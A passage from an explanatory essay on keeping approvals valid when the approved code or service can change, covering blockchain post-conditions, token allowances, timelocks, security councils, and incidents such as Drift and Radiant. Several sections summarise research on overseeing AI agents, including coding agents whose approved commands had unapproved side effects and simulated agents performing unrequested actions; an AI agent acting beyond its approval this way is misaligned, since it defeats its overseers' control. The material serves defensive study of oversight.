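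Checking and acting in one indivisible step isn't enough if a dishonest operator controls the check. A server could accept a request to send the email only if its code still had a certain hash, and an honest operator might offer this to protect customers from unexpected upgrades. But the operator's own software would compare the hashes, so a dishonest operator could make the check always succeed. Attestation can tie the check more closely to the use. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, if the hardware is sound, a server running unlogged software can't decrypt the request.

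## Approving a permitted result instead of the code

An overseer who can't read a target's code, or can't rely on it staying the same, can approve a result instead. The overseer states what the action may change, and software outside the target rejects anything else. For the deposit, the overseer might require that the owner's account lose at most 100 tokens and gain at least 95 shares, the units the contract uses to record each depositor's claim. If the contract were upgraded before the deposit, the approval would still cover the new code as long as its results met those limits.

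### Limits on what goes out and what comes in

The simplest limit is a spending cap. On Ethereum, a contract can take tokens from someone's account only up to an allowance that the owner has recorded with the token's contract. If the allowance is 100, replacement code at the deposit address can't take more than 100. However, an allowance that stays open after the deposit is also a risk.

A cap doesn't ensure that the owner gets anything in return, so token exchanges add a minimum. Uniswap, a service for exchanging tokens, describes three settings that apps usually offer: the least the user will accept, the most the user will pay, and a deadline. Other people's trades may move the price before the user's trade runs. If the user would receive less than the minimum, the trade fails and the user keeps the original tokens.

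When the target can change, it matters whose code enforces the limit. Ethereum's *ERC-5143* adds protection against bad prices to vaults, which are contracts that take deposits and issue shares. The basic vault standard lacks this protection, and an ordinary account that deposits directly has no other way to cancel if it would get too few shares. But the check is part of the vault's own code, so an operator who can replace that code can also remove the check. It therefore protects depositors from price changes in an honestly run vault, but not from new code.

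The owner can move the check out of the vault by depositing through a small contract that compares the owner's balances before and after, and cancels the whole transaction if they break the limit. This works well for the 100 tokens, because a separate contract records those balances, but less well for the shares, because a standard vault records its own. The small contract would get the share count from the replaced code, which could report 95 shares without letting the owner redeem any of them.

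### Post-conditions on Stacks

The Stacks blockchain itself enforces limits on a transaction's results. Stacks' *Overview* explains that an app can attach post-conditions to a user's transaction, which state what assets may move and how much. The user's wallet displays these conditions, and the user signs them along with the rest of the transaction. The contract can't alter them, and the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the result of running the contract's code violates any of them.

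In one example, a user wants to donate 5 STX, the blockchain's currency, but the contract is written to take 100. The signed condition allows exactly 5, so the donation fails. By default, any transfer that the conditions don't mention also cancels the transaction, so nobody has to foresee each particular theft. In Stacks' *Examples*, a buyer tries to purchase a digital collectible for 2 STX, and the purchase fails because the contract would also take some of the buyer's other tokens.

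Post-conditions track who sends an asset and how much, but not who owns it afterwards. An overseer could require the deposit contract to send at least 95 shares, but the condition would hold even if the contract sent them to someone else. If the contract creates new shares for each deposit, as vaults typically do, the overseer can't write even that condition, because creating tokens doesn't count as a transfer.

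The strict default can also be hard to use. According to the proposal *Improved Post-Conditions*, some financial apps move assets through several contracts in ways that are difficult or impossible to predict, so users switch to a permissive mode that allows any unlisted transfer. Stacks now offers a third mode, introduced in the proposal, that restricts only what leaves the signer's account. In the discussion, one participant objected that some people keep their money in a wallet contract and sign from a different account, so the new mode protects the wrong account. The reply was that such a wallet should limit its own outgoing transfers.

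The app's developer usually writes the conditions, so an attacker who altered the app's website, as happened to Bybit's signers, could also loosen the conditions. The wallet would display the new conditions, but the user would have to notice that they were looser.

### What the limit misses in the deposit

Suppose the overseer of the deposit has a reliable way to count the shares. The limit still stops only some kinds of replacement code:

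| What the new code does | Does the limit stop it? |
|---|---|
| Takes 1,000 tokens | yes |
| Takes 100 tokens and issues 10 shares | yes |
| Issues 95 shares but lets only the operator withdraw | no |
| Issues 95 shares and later charges a 50% withdrawal fee | no |

In the original deposit example, the replacement code lets only the operator withdraw. The limit caps the loss at 100 tokens but doesn't prevent it.

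The same limit would protect a token exchange much better, because once the exchange is complete, the user holds the other token and no longer depends on the exchange's code. A depositor still depends on the vault's code until the money comes back. Even an honest vault may be unable to pay everyone at once. *Security Considerations When Integrating ERC-4626 Vaults* warns that a full withdrawal can fail when a vault has too little money available. The overseer could require the same transaction to withdraw one share as a test, but this would show only that a small withdrawal worked at that moment.

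### How EffectMatch compares results

Outside blockchains, a result can include changes to many kinds of records, and some of those changes may come from code not named in the approved request. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) reports tests of a coding agent in a constructed environment. The approved command had an unapproved extra effect in 9 of 20 runs, and in 8 of those 9 the agent ran the command exactly as approved. Binding the approval to the recorded request brought no significant improvement.

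*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that checks lasting changes before an agent continues its work. In the paper's main example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid. This sets off a trigger, a rule that the company's database runs automatically when a record changes, and the trigger adds a notification. Nobody approved the notification, and the agent's command doesn't mention it.

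Let A be the approved outcome, the collection of lasting changes that the approver accepts for this one execution. Let E be the observed outcome, the collection of lasting changes that the execution makes within a defined boundary. In the example,

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}.

Repeated changes count separately, so two identical notifications aren't the same as one. EffectMatch gives one of three verdicts:

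| Verdict | Is E known to be complete? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | E = A |
| Diverged | yes | E ≠ A |
| Indeterminate | no | none possible |

This is stricter than a spending cap because a missing change also counts as a divergence. If EffectMatch can't establish that it has observed every change, the verdict is indeterminate, even when every change it has observed matches A.

The invoice update goes through these steps:

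1. The application approves A. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution.
2. EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could make a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and otherwise it refuses to start.
3. The database runs the command in a transaction that stays open, so nothing is final yet. The command reports success.
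4. EffectMatch collects the database's records of what changed, including changes that triggers made. These records form E.
5. E contains a notification that A lacks, so the verdict is diverged. The database undoes both changes, which leaves the invoice pending and removes the notification.
6. EffectMatch saves the rejection, so that a program which starts later doesn't treat the invoice as paid.

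An administrator could have added the trigger after someone approved the agent's command, without changing the command's text. EffectMatch evaluates the notification the same way regardless of when the trigger was added. In step 2, it still compares the database's triggers and functions with a list the company registered in advance, because it must establish where the code could write before it can treat E as complete. An unregistered function can stop the operation.

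Many remote services can't hold a change open for inspection. If EffectMatch controls the only route to such a service, it builds the request itself from A and then reads back the result. With other services, it can only restrict the request and examine whatever evidence is available afterwards. In both cases, a bad verdict blocks later steps but doesn't undo the change. For example, if a payment service's reply gets lost, the verdict may be indeterminate. EffectMatch then won't resend the payment, because doing so could pay the supplier twice, and the application has to find out whether the first payment went through.

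### What the tests measured

The results depend on where A came from. For three database tasks and twelve business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, Zhang and colleagues specified the approved outcomes by hand from the public request, the starting data and the business rules. For a larger set of 206 business tasks, they ran each task once without faults and used the saved result as A. The larger test therefore shows how well EffectMatch enforces a correct answer it already has, not how easily anyone could write one.

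They ran each of the 206 tasks three times in each condition. "Stop on error" is a simpler safeguard that discards the changes if a tool reports an error.

| Condition | No safeguard | Stop on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct final states, of 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| One call left out: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| One call repeated: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

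The simpler safeguard lost 21 correct results because the agent's saved steps included an error it had recovered from. EffectMatch correctly accepted the runs in which leaving out or repeating a call didn't change the final result.

In the twelve business tasks with handwritten outcomes, the researchers introduced faults that omitted a change, repeated one, altered a value or changed an extra field. These faults produced a wrong result in 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions, or 117 runs. In the three database tasks, it rejected another 27 wrong results. A rule that inspected only the submitted command caught none of those 27, because the command was unchanged.

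The researchers then removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time:

| Part removed | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Comparison of E with A | all 27 wrong database results and all 117 wrong business results became final |
| Complete observation | an extra change became final in 20 of 20 runs |
| Check on who supplied A | an approval from the wrong source passed in 20 of 20 |
| Single use of an approval | reuse caused a duplicate effect in 20 of 20 |
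| Saved verdict | a later step ran despite a known mismatch in 20 of 20 |
| Link between the checked and the final version | a different version became final in 20 of 20 |
| Fresh check of the database's permissions | the change became final under altered permissions in 20 of 20 |

In a test, removing the link between versions recreated the TOCTOU fault inside the defence. EffectMatch checked a version of the invoice marked "paid", but a version marked "cancelled" replaced it and became final.

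The perfect scores are not very surprising, because if A is right and E is complete, any difference between them is a mismatch by definition, and the researchers had placed the faults where EffectMatch could observe them. The tests show that the parts work together, but not how often A would be wrong or E incomplete in a real company. In another test, with three live agent set-ups on six tasks, EffectMatch initially saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three succeeded after a correction to how the system handled the end of a task.

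Another experiment shows why inspecting the request can't replace this comparison. It used 38 pairs of cases in which the information before execution was identical, but one case in each pair had a hidden effect. An approver who sees only that information has to treat both cases in a pair alike, so one who approves x of the harmless cases can block at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 and withheld approval from the other 30. Observation after execution correctly distinguished the harmful case from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

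### Writing the result down in advance

One of the twelve business tasks shows how much an approver has to specify. A customer has ordered a phone, which has arrived, and a case, which hasn't shipped, and wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled. A has to state that the case becomes cancelled, that its refund is 35, that the refund uses the original split payment, and that the order becomes partially cancelled. Everything else has to stay the same. In one test the refund was 36, which an approval of just "cancel the order" would have allowed.

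Software can help by predicting effects. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a project's configuration files to predict what coding commands would do. Their predictions were exactly right for 13 of 17 workflows, compared with 9 when they used the command alone. Adding the predictions to the approval record reduced the number of effects it omitted from 10 to 3. But the predictions covered only six broad kinds of effect, such as changing files or using the network, so an overseer could learn that a command would change files but not which files, or what they would contain.

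People may also be reluctant to commit in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The group left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. It blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested activity than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked.

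That experiment didn't directly test systems like EffectMatch, because its rules covered categories of action and didn't compare results. It does suggest that ordinary users won't readily supply a precise A. The approach seems better suited to routine business operations, where a company can write the rules once and calculate A for each new order.

### Effects that the check can't see

EffectMatch compares lasting changes within its boundary. If a replaced program reads a customer list without altering it, a record of database changes won't show that the list was read. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limit for a related design, which doesn't cover effects outside the connection it monitors.

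This limit is serious for remote tools. In the postmark-mcp case, A might have been "one email to this customer", and the tool would have reported that result. But the report would have come from the same code that made the hidden copy. Unless something else had observed the outgoing request, the verdict should have been indeterminate.

Reading back a remote record helps only with the fields that someone reads. In a test on GitHub, EffectMatch's developers compared five fields of an issue (a bug report or discussion in a project) after changing it. The comparison caught all 40 altered titles, but couldn't show who had altered them and would have missed a change to anything outside the five fields.

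Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest combining several sources of evidence, such as isolated trial runs, tracking of outgoing data and comparisons of network behaviour between versions. This evidence might reveal a new recipient even when nobody can read the service's code, but a service can still pass data on from its own computers, where the customer can't see it.

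### Payments, messages and disclosures

Rollback works for the invoice because the database hasn't yet made the change final. *Cordon* (2026), a system for AI agents, applies the same idea to outgoing actions by holding them until it has checked the whole task. An email can wait in an outbox while software compares its recipients and text with the approval. Once the email is sent, Cordon can only record what happened or try to compensate for it.

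The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that delivered messages and completed payments often can't be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism. A refund may repair a mistaken purchase, but as Zhou and Zhang observe, it can't reverse an unauthorised disclosure. Once someone else has read a confidential email, detecting the copy may prevent another but won't make the email secret again.

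### Restricting what the target can reach

If nobody can reliably observe or undo an effect, the safest course is to make it impossible. Isolation keeps a program from reaching other files, accounts or networks. Narrow permissions give it only the access its task requires. Neither depends on which code runs, as long as the target's operator can't change the restrictions.

Bhatt and colleagues' wallpaper tool later starts uploading the user's documents. If the tool runs on the user's computer in an isolated space that contains only pictures, the new code finds no documents. Similarly, the owner of the 100 tokens can make the deposit from an account that holds nothing else. The replacement code could still take the deposit, but it couldn't reach the owner's other money.

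Isolation also makes results easier to check. EffectMatch relies on network restrictions around the database, because a program with free access to the internet could cause effects that the database would not record. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that apply similar restrictions to agents' tool servers and to browser requests. In other systems, the agent never holds the passwords and keys. An intermediary keeps them and carries out only permitted requests.

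A restriction has to block the specific harm. Limiting an email tool to one email service wouldn't stop a hidden copy sent through the same service. A gateway that holds the service's key and builds each message from the approved recipient and text would stop it, because the tool could no longer add a recipient. But many tools need broad access to do their ordinary work. A tool that summarises a company's customer records and emails the summary to a manager needs access to both the records and email. If its code were replaced, the new code could put confidential details into the summary, even if the summary went only to the approved address.

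## Expiring approvals and delayed changes

In the deposit example, an hour passes between the approval and the deposit, but many approvals stay usable for months or years. A standing approval can be used repeatedly until it expires or someone withdraws it, even if the target changes. The risk depends on how long the approval lasts and how quickly the operator can change the target. An overseer can make the approval expire sooner, and some operators accept a delay before their own changes take effect.

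### Permissions that stay open

The token allowance that caps what a contract can take is a standing approval. Suppose the owner of the 100 tokens wants to lend them through a lending service:

1. The owner tells the token's contract which address may spend the tokens and how many, in this case the lending contract and 100.
2. The token's contract records the allowance.
3. When a borrower turns up, the lending contract asks the token's contract to move tokens out of the owner's account. The token's contract checks that the request comes from the permitted address and that the allowance and the balance are large enough.
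4. The token's contract moves the tokens and reduces the allowance by the same amount. The rest has no end date.

Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approve Once, Regret Forever* that a lending service needs an allowance because the lender isn't present to sign when a borrower arrives. The lender could instead hand over the tokens in advance, but an allowance lets the lender keep them and withdraw the permission through the token's contract, even if the lending service has stopped working. However, people often allow more than they need. In one of the paper's examples, a lender allows 100 tokens and offers only 10 for loans, so a fault in the service could cost the lender all 100.

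Coding agents create standing approvals when a user answers a permission request with "always allow". The agent typically stores the command's text, or a pattern that matches it, not the program it starts. A project's test command, for example, runs whatever the project's files define as its tests. A colleague who edits those files changes what the user has allowed, and the agent doesn't ask again.

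Online apps get similar access. A user who connects a scheduling app to a calendar agrees to a list of permissions, such as reading and editing events, and the calendar service gives the app a digital key. Many services let the app keep renewing its access until the user withdraws it. The permission names the app and the kinds of data, but the app's operator can later rewrite the code or sell the business. If the business is sold, the buyer may also get the access.

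### Unlimited allowances to replaceable code

An allowance specifies the spender's address. If that address belongs to a proxy, every later implementation can use the allowance, so the owner has in effect approved code that nobody has written yet. New code can take at most the smaller of the allowance and the account's balance. With an unlimited allowance, that is the entire balance, including tokens that arrive years later.

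In the Radiant theft of October 2024, for example, the attackers took over Radiant's group wallet and then, according to Revoke.cash, a service for withdrawing approvals, pushed an update to the lending contracts. They took tokens from users' own accounts as well as from Radiant. Beyond Identity's *Radiant Capital statement after crypto hack* quotes a warning from the security firm Ancilia, which had seen transfers out of users' accounts through a Radiant contract and suspected the new implementation. Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem* told users to withdraw their approvals on all four blockchains where it operated. Someone who had withdrawn all their deposits months earlier but left an approval in place could still lose money.

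Unlimited allowances are common. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallets, counted 1,146,213 transactions that granted one on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, or about 3,000 a day. Some owners have probably withdrawn their allowances since, so the figure doesn't show how many are still open. Twenty of the wallets in the study warned about one form of unlimited allowance but not about another with the same effect.

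An allowance can be dangerous even if the spender's code never changes. Ruaro and colleagues estimate that attackers have stolen more than $65 million since 2020 by exploiting contracts that hold other people's allowances. They examined 424,676 Ethereum contracts that had received allowances, flagged 32,582 as possibly open to this misuse, and confirmed the fault in 410. An old allowance can also outlast the service it was for. White's *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* describes thefts through a payment contract that the marketplace Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. Former customers' permissions still worked. A rescuer moved 23,155 digital collectibles to safety and promised to return them once their owners had withdrawn the permissions.

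Automated programs can leave allowances open too. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, analysed a trading program's losses. The program granted allowances to unfamiliar contracts as it traded, and its design relied on each contract using up its allowance during the trade.

The simplest protection is to allow the exact amount. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), a study of purchases by AI agents, compares several ways of permitting a payment:

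| Form of permission | Fixes who gets paid? | Stops late payment? | Leaves an allowance afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the exact amount | no | no | no |
| Unlimited allowance | no | no | yes |
| Signed permit that creates an allowance | no | no | no |
| Signed one-off transfer with a deadline | yes | yes | no |

A signed permit's deadline only limits when someone can register the permit. The resulting allowance has no deadline. In a test reported in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a program spent such an allowance 30 days after the agent's authority to buy had expired.

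### Drift Protocol, April 2026

An old approval can cause a loss even when nobody replaces the target. On 1 April 2026, attackers took control of Drift Protocol, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, and withdrew about $285 million.

According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), Drift had a five-person Security Council, any two of whom could immediately change the protocol's administrator. The attackers used misleading requests to get two members to sign transactions that handed over control. Ordinary Solana transactions expire about 90 seconds after signing, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). But Solana also offers a "durable nonce", a stored value that keeps a signed transaction usable until someone with the right authority advances it. Durable nonces have ordinary uses, such as signing on an offline computer, but here they kept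 the council members' signatures usable until the attackers were ready to take control.

The attackers appear to have had two signatures by 23 March. Four days later Drift replaced a council member, which invalidated those signatures. By 30 March they had deceived enough members of the new council to start again. On 1 April the attackers waited until Drift had made a routine test withdrawal, took control about a minute later, and emptied the service in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes.

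The target did not change after approval, since the members had signed the same transactions that ran, and the code those transactions acted on was the same. The requests misdescribed what the members were agreeing to, and the signatures remained usable after the occasion for them had passed. Binding the signatures to a particular council helped a little, because replacing a council member invalidated the old signatures, but this only made the attackers repeat the deception. A 90-second limit would have forced them to use each signature almost at once, when the member who gave it might still have noticed something odd.

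BlockSec also criticises the lack of a delay between the council's decision and its effect. Crowell & Moring recommends a wait of 24, 48 or 72 hours for major financial or administrative actions. Such a wait would have given Drift's staff time to find and stop the transfer of control, though it wouldn't have prevented the misleading requests.

### How much time a timelock gives

A timelock enforces a delay between announcing a change and the change taking effect. For an upgradeable contract, the operator first submits the planned upgrade, including the address of the new implementation, to a contract that controls upgrades. That contract records the earliest time the upgrade can run and blocks it until then. During the delay, anyone can read the new code, and depositors who dislike it can withdraw.

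Whether they can leave in time depends on three delays. Let N be the notice period, d the time it takes to notice the announcement, c the time to decide and w the time to withdraw. Users get out before the change if

d + c + w < N.

Suppose the notice period is 48 hours, an overseer needs 12 hours to have someone read the new code and decide, and a withdrawal takes one hour. The overseer must then find the announcement within 35 hours to withdraw in time. An overseer who checks daily finds it within 24 hours and finishes within 37. One who checks weekly may not find it for 168 hours, five days after the new code took over. If the announcement comes at a random point in the week, the probability that the next weekly check falls within 35 hours is 35/168, or 21%. An operator who knows the schedule can reduce that probability to zero by announcing the change just after a check.

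The withdrawal can take much longer than an hour. Rollups are networks that process transactions in bulk and post the results to Ethereum, where contracts hold the users' deposits. Some make people wait before a withdrawal becomes final, so that others can challenge a false result. On Base, a rollup that grew out of the exchange Coinbase, the wait is five days by one route and one day by a faster one, according to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*. The same 48 hours' notice and 12 hours for deciding then give these results:

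| Checks | Withdrawal takes | Longest total | Chance of leaving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 1 hour | 37 hours | 100% |
| weekly | 1 hour | 181 hours | 21% |
| daily | 1 day | 60 hours | 50% |
| weekly | 1 day | 204 hours | 7% |
| daily | 5 days | 156 hours | 0% |
| weekly | 5 days | 300 hours | 0% |

Software that watches the timelock can alert users to a pending change within minutes, but even instant detection is useless if the withdrawal alone takes longer than the notice period. Revoking an allowance is quicker because it needs only one transaction with the token's contract.

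A timelock also protects the deposit if the approval expires soon enough. Suppose every upgrade needs 48 hours' notice, the overseer confirms that no upgrade is pending, and the approval expires after an hour. No new implementation can then take effect before the approval expires. This holds for any approval that expires before the notice period ends, as long as the timelock covers everything the overseer relied on, including the power to shorten the timelock. Once the tokens are in the contract, their owner still needs to watch for upgrade announcements.

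### Exit periods and control of upgrades

L2BEAT, which assesses rollups, defines the exit window in *The Risk Rosette Framework* as the delay before an upgrade takes effect minus the delays users face in leaving. If an upgrade takes effect after 12 days and a withdrawal takes five, the exit window is seven days.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* grades rollups by how little their users have to trust the operators. Stage 1 requires an exit window of at least seven days for upgrades by anyone other than a Security Council, and Stage 2 requires at least 30 days. A user who checks weekly could miss an announcement until the seven days were over, but would still have more than three weeks left to exit under the Stage 2 rule.

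In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* shortened the minimum time for challenging false results on Stage 1 rollups from seven days to five. The required exit window for these rollups stayed at seven days.

Using L2BEAT's data, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) found in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* that 111 of 129 rollup projects (86%) offered no window before an ordinary upgrade as of July 2025 and could install one at once. The figure counts projects, not deposits, so it doesn't show what share of users' money was exposed. In August 2025, Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reported that six rollups had met L2BEAT's updated Stage 1 requirements.

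Few of the recorded incidents involve harmful upgrades. Ishmaev and colleagues collected 32 incidents at rollups between June 2022 and August 2025, and 19 of them were halts, outages or slowdowns in the part that orders transactions. They argue that instant upgrades are still a serious hazard because a single bad one could trap everyone's funds. That seems right, though the record suggests that most operators have not abused the power to upgrade instantly so far. That record is only partly reassuring, because attackers can trick honest operators into signing away control, as they did with Radiant's signers.

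*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* examined every Ethereum contract up to September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies and that 32.2% of proxies allowed upgrades. The study set out to measure how developers use proxies, so its counts reveal little about who holds the upgrade keys. For rollups, Ishmaev and colleagues report that foundations and token holders' organisations usually control upgrades through a group wallet or a Security Council. But Kiepuszewski, speaking for L2BEAT in an undated talk, said that only a handful of projects had real councils. In the rest, he said, control lay with small internal groups that outsiders could hardly distinguish from one person with one key.

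Voting can be a weak form of control as well. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and won control of two applications holding $9.5 million. Even if honest voters hold a majority when the overseer approves an action, anyone who can afford enough tokens can outvote them later.

An emergency exit written into a contract doesn't solve this problem if the operator can upgrade the contract without delay. IPTF, a privacy task force at the Ethereum Foundation, points out that the operator can use such an upgrade to remove the exit.

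### Waiting before installing a new release

A publisher can release new code at any moment, but package users can delay installing it by setting the installer to ignore releases younger than a certain age. The installer then takes the newest release that is old enough. In the earlier example, package B's version 1.5.0 appeared on Wednesday and a colleague installed the project on Thursday. With a three-day wait, the installer would have chosen 1.4.2, which the overseer had read.

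The wait gives other people time to discover a harmful release. How much it helps depends on how quickly they do so:

| Harmful release | Time until discovery or public warning | Would a one-day wait have been enough? | Would a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | under 3 hours | yes | yes |
| Second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm | about 3 days | no, for the earliest releases | yes |
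| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | about 9 days | no | no |
| XZ Utils | about 5 weeks | no | no |

A seven-day wait would therefore have stopped the two attacks that reached the most packages or users, but not the two that were best hidden. Waiting would also work less well if everyone waited and discovering an attack depended on its victims. But some security researchers inspect new releases without needing to install them in a real project, so a general wait wouldn't stop all discovery.

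A version name can be older than the code it points to. The attacker who changed the Trivy action moved old tags to new code, so a rule that checked only the date version 0.33.0 first appeared would have let that code through. Waiting periods suit registries such as npm, where a version's files can't change, but actions referenced by movable tags still need to be pinned to a hash.

### Urgent repairs

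All of these protections also delay good changes. If an operator discovers a fault that lets anyone empty a contract, a 48-hour timelock leaves the fault open for another 48 hours. Announcing the fix may also reveal the fault, because attackers can compare the new code with the code still in use. A seven-day wait for package releases leaves a project exposed for a week after its supplier has published a fix. Exempting releases labelled as security fixes helps only if someone checks the label, since an attacker can put the same label on a malicious release.

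The pressure to change software quickly has grown. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that AI tools now find software flaws faster and more cheaply. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times the number a year earlier. Requiring a long review of every fix would leave many known flaws unfixed in the meantime.

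But hurried changes can also break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. The report doesn't establish how many came from hurried security fixes, so it is better evidence that well-meant changes can do damage than that AI-driven patching caused these outages.

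A common compromise is to delay ordinary changes but let an emergency council act at once. According to the blockchain development company Nadcab, an ordinary upgrade to Arbitrum, a large rollup, takes about 17 days and 8 hours, but nine of the council's 12 members can approve an upgrade that takes effect without delay. For Stage 1, L2BEAT requires a council of at least eight people from sufficiently varied organisations, at least 75% of whom must agree.

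The number of signatures determines both how hard the council is to corrupt and how easily absences can block a repair. If k of n members must sign, an attacker has to corrupt or deceive k of them, while n − k + 1 absences are enough to prevent any action:

| Council | Signatures needed | Members an attacker needs | Absences that block a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in April 2026 | 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
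| Smallest council allowed at Stage 1 | 6 of 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 |

Drift's council could act even if three members were away, but this meant that two deceived members could give away everything. Arbitrum's rule also tolerates three absences but is much harder to abuse, mainly because its council is larger.

An overseer can still infer less from a timelock when a council has the power to make changes instantly. The overseer of the deposit might confirm that no upgrade is waiting, and the council might then install one 30 minutes later. Stage 2 limits this by letting a council act only on errors that the contracts themselves can demonstrate, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other, but many faults wouldn't show up this way. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of Ethereum, warns against moving to Stage 2 too quickly,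 especially if developers neglect the proof system to get there.

A power to pause is narrower than a power to replace code. Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks to give the others time to respond. In the Neutron attack, operators halted two connected blockchains before the attacker could cash out everything, and $1.8 million of the $9.5 million at stake was lost. The halt also kept everyone else from using the larger chain, Cosmos Hub, for about a day. If users might need to withdraw to escape a bad upgrade, any pause on withdrawals counts towards w, so an operator who can pause withdrawals for two weeks needs to give more than two weeks' notice.

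### Contracts that nobody can change

An operator can also permanently give up the power to upgrade the contract. The overseer then needs no timelock for the contract's own code, because that code can't change after the overseer checks it, but nobody can repair it either.

Tornado Cash shows both effects. In 2023, its main pools were safe from the attacker who had captured its governance, because their code couldn't change. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports a later warning from Ethereum Foundation researchers that part of the cryptography in those contracts is no longer secure. The contracts held about $491 million at the time. Since no one could fix them, the foundation told users to withdraw over the following weeks. The code hadn't changed since it was reviewed, but it no longer gave the protection the reviewers had expected.

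Freezing a contract also preserves its last upgrade, including any flaws. Aztec Connect, a private transaction service, stopped taking deposits in March 2023. Its developers changed the main contract in April 2024 without an outside audit, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. They also gave up their administrative keys, presumably after that change, since they needed the keys to make it. In June 2026 an attacker stole about $2.1 million by exploiting a flaw in how the contract checked transactions. Halborn notes that the developers could not fix the flaw or intervene.

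Later that month, the governance body of the developers' newer network, Aztec, gave up the power to change the network's main contract. The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports that users kept a way to withdraw even if the network's operators stop cooperating. That exit is useful only if users learn of a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

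IPTF describes a compromise in which developers put the essential rules in a contract that can't change and leave only operating settings adjustable. For the deposit, the permanent contract could guarantee withdrawals and cap the fee, and the operator could still adjust the fee below the cap. Auditors would have to confirm that no adjustable setting lets anyone bypass the permanent rules. A bug in those rules would also be permanent, so developers have good reason to keep that contract small.
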